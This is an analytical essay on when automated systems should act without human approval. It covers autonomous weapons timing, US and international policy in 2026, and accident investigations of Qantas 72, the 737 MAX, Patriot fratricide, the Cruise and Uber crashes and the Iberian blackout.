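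*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes giving learned systems similar authority. It suggests fully automating the balancing of smart grids within milliseconds, provided that designers build in safety limits and fallbacks. Restoring service after a failure would still require human approval, which is how Britain divided the work in 2019. The paper describes no grid that operates this way. Conventional relays already act in milliseconds, so a learned system would have to offer another advantage, such as choosing better which customers to disconnect.

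*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes drones that would predict how a wildfire will spread and coordinate its suppression. This is also a proposal and has not been deployed. Unlike a circuit breaker, the drones would have many possible actions, and sending water to one place could leave another to burn. They also could not be tested every year, because that would require setting a large forest fire.

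## Weapons that fire without waiting for approval

A warship's last defence against missiles is more like a relay than like the firefighting drones, because engineers can describe the danger in advance and the weapon can do little except fire or hold its fire. Navies have let such weapons fire by themselves since about 1980, when the US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service. People now disagree about how far to extend that permission.

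### Seconds to stop a missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. A radar *H* metres above the water can detect a missile flying at *h* metres from at most about

distance in km = 4.1 × (√*H* + √*h*)

A radar 20 metres above the sea has a line of sight to a missile flying at 5 metres once the missile is within 27 km. Reflections from the waves delay detection, and the computer needs several radar returns to establish a track, so 20 km is a more realistic tracking range. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 67 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 20 seconds.

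The crew has less time than that, because the interceptor must reach the missile and destroy it far enough away that debris doesn't hit the ship. Suppose that distance is at least 2 km and the interceptor also flies at 1,000 metres per second. The ship then has to fire at the faster missile within 16 seconds of detecting it. To allow a second shot if the first misses, the second interceptor must leave when the missile is 4 km away. If the ship needs two seconds to see that the first one missed, the first interception has to happen at 6 km, so the first interceptor must leave when the missile is 12 km away, 8 seconds after detection. Against the slower missile, the ship has 58 seconds to fire if it takes one shot, and 53 seconds if it leaves time for a second.

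An operator who takes ten seconds to judge a target can therefore defend the ship from the slow missile with time to spare, but loses the second shot against the fast one. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the other, losing that shot raises the missile's chance of getting through from 9% to 30%. If four fast missiles arrive together, the operator has four seconds for each. Sending more weapons than the defenders can handle at once is called a *saturation attack*.

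The time available to respond varies even more on land. A grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 250 metres per second, arrives in 0.4 seconds, so Israel's Trophy system, which destroys such projectiles just before they hit, has to be automatic. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 33 seconds to arrive if the defenders detect it 1 km away, which gives a crew enough time to judge one drone but not ten.

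Holding back an automatic defence can be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away over the Red Sea. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds.

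### Three modes on an Aegis ship

Aegis, the US Navy system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, lets the crew choose how much to leave to the computer. The levels in the last column are approximate.

| Mode | What the computer does | What the operator does | Place on the ten-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Chooses the target and fires | In the loop, level 4 or below |
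| Automatic special | Does everything except fire | Presses the fire button | In the loop, level 5 |
| Automatic | Chooses the target and fires | Watches and can order it to stop | On the loop, level 6 or 7 |

Even in fully automatic mode, the computer may fire only at objects whose direction, height and speed meet criteria that people set beforehand. Inagaki recommends this kind of advance approval, and it works here because people can describe before the fight how missiles will behave.

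The right mode depends on the ship's surroundings as well as the missile's speed. In wartime, far from land, a crew may expect missiles and see few airliners. In peacetime, beside a busy air route, the same crew would have no more time to respond to a missile, but it will almost certainly face none, and the computer could mistake any of the hundreds of airliners nearby for one. Automatic firing there would mostly add a risk of killing passengers.

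If the computer fires within eight seconds to leave time for a second shot, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to judge the target can't do so in time to veto the first. The supervisor can still limit the damage by switching the weapon off after its first mistake, but that is too late for the first victims, such as the crews of the friendly aircraft that US Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003.

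### What is known about weapons in use

Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves have existed for decades, and not all of them are defensive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* mentions Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The Harpy arguably fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack its own targets after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator.

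Other drones attack a target that a person has chosen and need no radio link for the last part of the flight. Just Security gives the Switchblade 600 as an example. In earlier versions, the operator piloted the drone until the final dive, and its guidance could keep following the selected target if the link failed. Such a drone can still hit something other than the chosen target.

There is less evidence of wider autonomy. A Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone to the gas station and its software then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. Investigators based this on a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and on software that seemed to choose targets by their appearance.

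| Weapon or attack | What the machine did | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Trophy | Intercepted missiles and grenades | Switched it on and set limits | Well established |
| Switchblade 600 | Followed a target without a link | Chose the target | Well established as a capability |
| Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, June 2025 | Corrected its path and prioritised targets after losing the signal | Selected groups of targets on a screen | Reported by Just Security |
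| Gas station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Selected the object to hit | Chose the gas station | Press investigation of wreckage |
| Russia's V2U drone, from February 2025 | Searched for, selected and attacked targets | Launched it | Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party |
| Turkish-made Kargu-2 in Libya | Attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link | Unclear | UN report of 2021; the maker disputes that it acted autonomously |

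People can have very different roles in operating the same hardware. Anduril, a US weapons company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", since they can carry out a whole mission on their own. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each attack. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but they can seldom tell which mode its users had chosen.

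Journalists also call some systems "AI weapons" even though they don't fire anything. Israel's Lavender and The Gospel produce lists of suspected targets in Gaza, and Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons. People approve the attacks on these targets, although automation bias can make their approval a formality.

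Militaries could settle many of these questions but rarely do. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on its review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. Waymo publishes its mileage, but no military publishes how long its weapons spent in automatic mode, how many harmless objects they tracked, or how often they fired at one. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a false-activation rate even for Phalanx, which has been in service for more than 45 years.

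KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and some were not weapons, so the audit is more informative about supervision than about accidents.

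### The American rules

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on factors such as the time available. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each shot.

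An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields it. The directive exempts some defences from this senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- It attacks equipment, such as missiles or drones, and not people.
- It locally defends a base, ship or vehicle that has people in it.
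- It is meant to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks".

These limits match the theory fairly well. They describe cases where a person may be too slow, the target is easy to recognise, and a missed activation could kill the people the weapon protects. Exempt weapons must still pass the department's ordinary testing and approval.

Weapons can also be exempt for reasons other than a shortage of time. Another clause covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous craft against equipment, even if the attack is not time-critical and nobody is aboard the craft. The directive also does not apply to mines, which explode without anyone's approval, possibly years after they are laid. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews, according to Breaking Defense.

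### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted a chapter on the future in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter describes today's systems as ones in which a person initiates each action, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-step scale, that is a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

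The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI and says automation does not replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter is therefore evidence that planners expect US forces to fight this way, but not that US forces already do.

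On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. No updated text was publicly known by 5 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or, as with the targeting doctrine, finished the document without releasing it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked how the new version would stop US weapons from attacking US troops. He said an enemy might also trick a hastily fielded system into such an attack. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, had already refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous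 Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's February rejection of that limit as a sign that the department would not uphold meaningful safeguards.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he signed a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system and asks for legal reviews within 10 days, but leaves the rules on use unchanged. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027.

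The speed Hegseth refers to is mostly that of buying weapons, which takes months or years. A ship with 16 seconds to stop a missile needs an automatic weapon, but this does not mean its designers have only weeks to test it. If anything, the short time in battle is a reason to test longer, because nobody will be able to correct the weapon's mistakes as they happen.

Some members of Congress want the rules to cover earlier steps in the process. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposes treating the whole chain of software between sensor and weapon as a weapon system in its own right. A rule about who fires the weapon achieves little if software has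 already chosen the target and the operator has no time to check it. The House passed its bill in July, but neither chamber had passed a final version by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### From missiles to people

Militaries give three practical reasons for letting weapons other than missile defences fire without approval. First, a force whose weapons act in seconds will beat one that waits for approval. Second, cheap drones arrive in numbers that no crew can judge one by one. Third, an enemy can jam the radio link near the target, and a drone that needs approval then can't attack. A commander who insists on approval may have to send soldiers closer to the front to provide it. The White House also says that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians.

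The International Committee of the Red Cross is concerned that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explains. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Those judgements are hard to make about an attack whose target, time and place are unknown. The Red Cross also doubts that a machine can recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. Human Rights Watch has warned of gaps in accountability when an attack goes wrong, because the operator did not choose the victim and the programmer did not see the battlefield.

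Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons disagree less about missile defence than their slogans suggest. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position and wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. A Phalanx that fires only at incoming missiles, within limits set by its crew, could remain legal under either proposal.

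The need for such a defence does not apply to attacks on people. An object flying at 1,000 metres per second just above the waves towards a warship is almost certainly a missile. People are much harder to classify. Suppose a drone searches a district with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, recognises 95% of the fighters, and mistakes 2% of the civilians for fighters. It would attack 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. Unlike a missile, a fighter may also surrender a second after the software has correctly classified him.

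Attackers are also usually under less time pressure than defenders. A defender has to respond when the missile comes, but an attacker can usually choose when to strike, though waiting risks losing a target that can move, unlike the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Even when a person poses an immediate threat, a machine may be able to stop the projectile instead of attacking the person, as Trophy does when someone fires a grenade at a tank.

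Jamming is a better argument than speed for letting drones choose targets, but it is a separate one, because more time would not restore a jammed drone's link to its operator. Aegis operators could go back to approving each shot if they had ten times as long to respond. Militaries can also deal with jamming without giving up approval. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones connected by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range. A drone can also break off the attack when it loses contact. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to do this, or to ask an operator, if they cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. Breaking off means losing a drone and perhaps an opportunity, whereas a ship that holds fire when a missile is seconds away may itself be lost.

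The hardest cases involve targets that fall between missiles and individual people, such as tanks, which are equipment but have crews inside. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm that a commander sends against a particular formation of tanks, spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes before launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them, they may attack tanks that nobody selected, or vehicles that were never part of the formation. The commander did choose a target, but that decision went out of date while the drones were on their way, much as an "Abort" message does when an aircraft passes V1. A short time limit on such approvals would be more useful than asking whether a person was "in the loop" at launch.

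AI can also catch mistakes before an attack. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. For a fixed target that planners have studied for days, this check would help more than firing faster.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he had distrusted the new system. Ground radars, which can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, found nothing. Investigators later concluded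 that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

A missile fired from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, 90 times as long as the fast missile takes to reach the ship. That left time for evidence from a second kind of sensor that did not share the satellites' weakness. Surprise attacks are also so rare that, as with emergency braking, most alarms will be false. If the chance of an attack on any one night were one in a million, and the chance of a false alarm were one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

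Nobody can know how close the world came to nuclear war, though the case is often told as if Petrov alone prevented one. He could not launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for the radars. An automatic system could have applied part of his reasoning by requiring satellites and radars to agree before it raised an alarm. Its designers would have been less likely to program it to treat five missiles as too few for a real attack.

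Delay made sense in 1983 because a mistaken counterattack would have been irreversible, while waiting a few minutes carried little risk for the Soviet Union, whose missile submarines could have struck back even after an American attack. By contrast, a ship's crew with 16 seconds left has no second source of evidence to wait for, and may not survive to respond if waiting is a mistake.

### When both sides automate

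In 1983 a machine could only raise an alarm, but if two opposing forces both let machines fire, each side's response can trigger the other's, even if every machine works as its designers intended. Suppose a patrol drone strays towards a ship and the ship's defences shoot it down. A shore battery programmed to fire at whatever shot down the drone then attacks the ship, and the ship's computer fires back. A leader might need ten minutes to hear about the first step and telephone the other side. If each step takes 20 seconds, 30 steps could happen in that time.

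Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010. US share prices fell to about 9% below their opening level and largely recovered within little more than half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. An exchange's automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the fall, but there is no equivalent body that can halt two opposing armies.

No war is known to have started or grown in this way, so the argument rests on reasoning and on comparisons such as this one. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that opaque AI systems and a faster pace of operations increase the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He also said that AI was displacing human judgement in the nuclear domain. In September the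 United States proposed that it and China notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Such notices could keep a crisis from spreading, but diplomats would send the first one long after the machines had exchanged fire.

Limiting what machines may fire at is more promising. When a ship destroys an incoming missile, it kills nobody and damages nothing on the other side's territory, so the exchange can end there. A weapon that automatically fires back at the launcher gives the opponent a new reason to respond. The conditions in Directive 3000.09 about local defence and equipment therefore guard against escalation as well as against misidentifying people. Shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake could still lead to escalation.

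### What states agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements.

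The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to a summary of press reports in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them, and diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks with procedural objections. *The Guardian* listed France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR counted them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

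The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. States kept the two-year schedule but dropped the word "negotiate". The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

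The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the conference and complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions. Before the conference, it had named the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations if the Geneva talks failed. A treaty could be adopted there without every country's consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the largest makers of these weapons could stay out.

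## What accident investigations found

Militaries publish little about how their automatic weapons behave in normal use, but a fatal mistake usually leads to an inquiry. Investigators have examined the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, as well as failures of airliners, driverless cars and a power grid. Many of these machines recorded what their sensors measured and what their computers did, so some reports cover the last seconds before an accident in great detail.

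| How the failure worked | Case | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Computers acted on false data | Qantas Flight 72 (2008) | At least 119 people injured |
| | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018, 2019) | 346 deaths |
| Computers misread a real situation | Patriot batteries in the Iraq war (2003) | 3 deaths |
| | Cruise car in San Francisco (2023) | One severe injury |
| The human backup existed in name only | Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona (2018) | 1 death |
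| Many machines acted alike | Iberian blackout (April 2025) | Spain and Portugal without power for up to 16 hours |
| | Waymo taxis in San Francisco (December 2025) | Blocked streets |

The groups overlap, since the Uber car also misidentified what its sensors detected. An accident alone does not show that automation was a mistake, because a person with the same information and time might have done no better.

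### Computers that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces this to one of three units that measure airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too high, so the A330's computers lower the nose when the angle rises too far.

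| Time after the first false data | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The autopilot disconnects and the captain flies by hand |
| 2 minutes 1 second | The computers pitch the aircraft down; the captain pulls back at once, without effect |
| About 2 seconds later | The controls respond again, after a loss of 150 feet |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | The computers pitch the aircraft down again, less steeply |
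| About 52 minutes | The aircraft lands at Learmonth |

The aircraft carried three units so that its computers could reject a faulty one. The computers normally used two of the readings, but if either differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false spike, but not a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s did not reveal this flaw.

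The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The captain handled the same data better than the software did. In the two minutes before the dive, he saw his airspeed and altitude readings fluctuate. According to the ATSB, he distrusted them and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. He also had height to spare, and the aircraft lost only 690 feet before it began to climb back. The accident doesn't show that an A330 would be safer without stall protection, because the fault caused such a dive once in more than 28 million flight hours and nobody has counted the stalls that the same software prevented.

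The Boeing 737 MAX had a weaker defence against a faulty sensor. A program called MCAS lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it mainly to meet certification rules on how the controls feel near a stall, not because time was short. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

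| | Qantas 72 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings the computer compared | Three | None | None |
| Height at the first wrong command | 37,000 feet | A few thousand feet | Less than 2,000 feet above the ground |
| Time from the first wrong command | About 2 seconds until the controls responded | About 9 minutes until the crash | Less than 4 minutes until the crash |
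| What the crew could do | Keep pulling back until the controls responded | Correct the stabiliser repeatedly, or cut power to its motor | Cut power to the motor, then turn a wheel by hand |

On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high, and an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The pilots' manuals had not mentioned MCAS.

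After that crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots that they could cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew did so in March 2019. By then the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabiliser's hand wheel very hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the speed.

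Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter a wrong MCAS command within about four seconds. In one of its simulator sessions, a test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The accident crews also faced false stall warnings and conflicting airspeed readings, so they first had to work out which problem was the dangerous one.

The best evidence that pilots could handle the fault comes from the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. The 737 crews had far longer to act than the Qantas captain, but his computers stopped on their own after two seconds, whereas MCAS kept going until someone found the switches that cut power to the motor.

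### Patriot and the missile that was an aircraft

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its crew of two. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's flight path fitted the system's stored criteria for such a missile, and the battery received no reply to its electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. Ten days later, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

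Patriot's data on the Tornado were real, unlike the false spikes on Flight 72, but its stored criteria fitted some friendly aircraft as well as missiles. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that phase of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000. A system with that error rate could track thousands of friendly aircraft in tests without a mistake. The rate among aircraft that came within range of a battery must have been higher, since many never did.

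The Tornado case is a poor argument for human approval, because a human crew decided to fire. They had about a minute, compared with 16 seconds for a ship's crew facing a fast missile, but they had little to check the classification against. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily compare their picture with that of other units. Their training focused on general types of threat and did not prepare them to recognise false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and had taught crews to trust the software.

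Another person with the same screen and the same minute to decide would probably have fired too, especially since waiting might have meant being hit. A link to the air controllers who were expecting the Tornado would have helped more than extra time.

### A safe state that was not safe

The Cruise accident on 2 October 2023 began with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

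| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crossing against the signal; the driverless car is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; it has accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | The car's computer sends braking and steering commands |
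| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) |

A computer could have avoided the first impact, since a braking command 0.78 seconds beforehand would have stopped the car in time. The car's actual command came about half a second too late. A driver typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another second. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would probably have hit the pedestrian, though Koopman argues that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. He also points out that the car accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that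 she would be gone in time. Accelerating left the car less time to respond.

After the collision, the software classified it as a side impact because the car's lidar had an obstructed view of the woman. The software was programmed to stay put after a frontal impact but pull over after a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat that position as unsuitable for stopping. Cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never recognised them. The car stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

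Even the engineers Cruise hired accepted that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. It had no need to move so soon, because the danger that justified acting without approval had passed, and a stationary car in a city lane mostly causes delay. If it had waited five seconds, people in Arizona would have been watching its cameras. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have preferred pulling over because critics had attacked the company for cars that blocked traffic.

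The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Despite the name, the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option. A car can meet the definition with a person underneath it. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with NHTSA for 950 vehicles, the same wrong response could follow a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

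The remote staff did not make up for the software's mistake. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no indication that the staff did, whereas Waymo's agent called them in Santa Monica. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise still classed it as minor.

### A safety driver who could not have been warned in time

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 mph killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB published a record of how the software classified the woman as the car approached.

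| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
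| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The sensors had detected her more than four seconds before that point, so the car had more than enough time to stop. The emergency arose only because the software did not use that time to brake.

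Uber had also programmed the car not to brake for one second after detecting an emergency. The software was meant to check the hazard during that second, because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. It did not alert the driver during the pause. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

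The one-second suppression of braking mattered a great deal because the car was still about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to take hold, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The car's original automatic brake might have done better still. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements for the investigators. The brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors.

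The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. Over the whole trip, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation that usually works, which agrees with the experiments on vigilance. Uber had cameras that could have revealed the habit but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

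Whether an attentive driver would have saved the woman depends on how early she was visible. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s² must notice her about 2.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond must notice her a second earlier. In the car's video she appears only about two seconds before impact, and Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that some normal drivers would have hit her. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

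Uber's driver was nominally on the loop throughout, and the system's design made her the main defence in an emergency. She would have had to act on her own observation alone, because the design gave her one second without a warning, which is less time than most people need to respond.

### Disconnections that caused more disconnections

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the first known European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

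Operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it only in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. When one of these plants disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power.

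| Time after the first large disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A transformer trips near Granada and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 19 seconds | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 20–21 seconds | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 22 seconds | Iberian frequency falls and the peninsula slips out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 24 seconds | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

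Protective devices disconnect a generator when the voltage is high enough to damage it, which is sensible for a single plant. In Spain, according to Power Magazine, each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and triggered the next disconnection. Including smaller losses in the preceding minute, the grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in about 78 seconds.

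A simple model shows why such a chain either fades or runs away. Suppose that losing 100 MW raises the voltage enough to disconnect another *r* × 100 MW, which disconnects *r*² × 100 MW, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total loss is

100 ÷ (1 − *r*) MW

If *r* is 0.5, the chain ends after 200 MW has disconnected. If *r* is 1 or more, it continues until little is left to disconnect. In Spain, each of the three large losses was bigger than the one before. This is consistent with a chain that could not stop by itself, although the losses don't measure *r* exactly because the voltage was also rising for other reasons.

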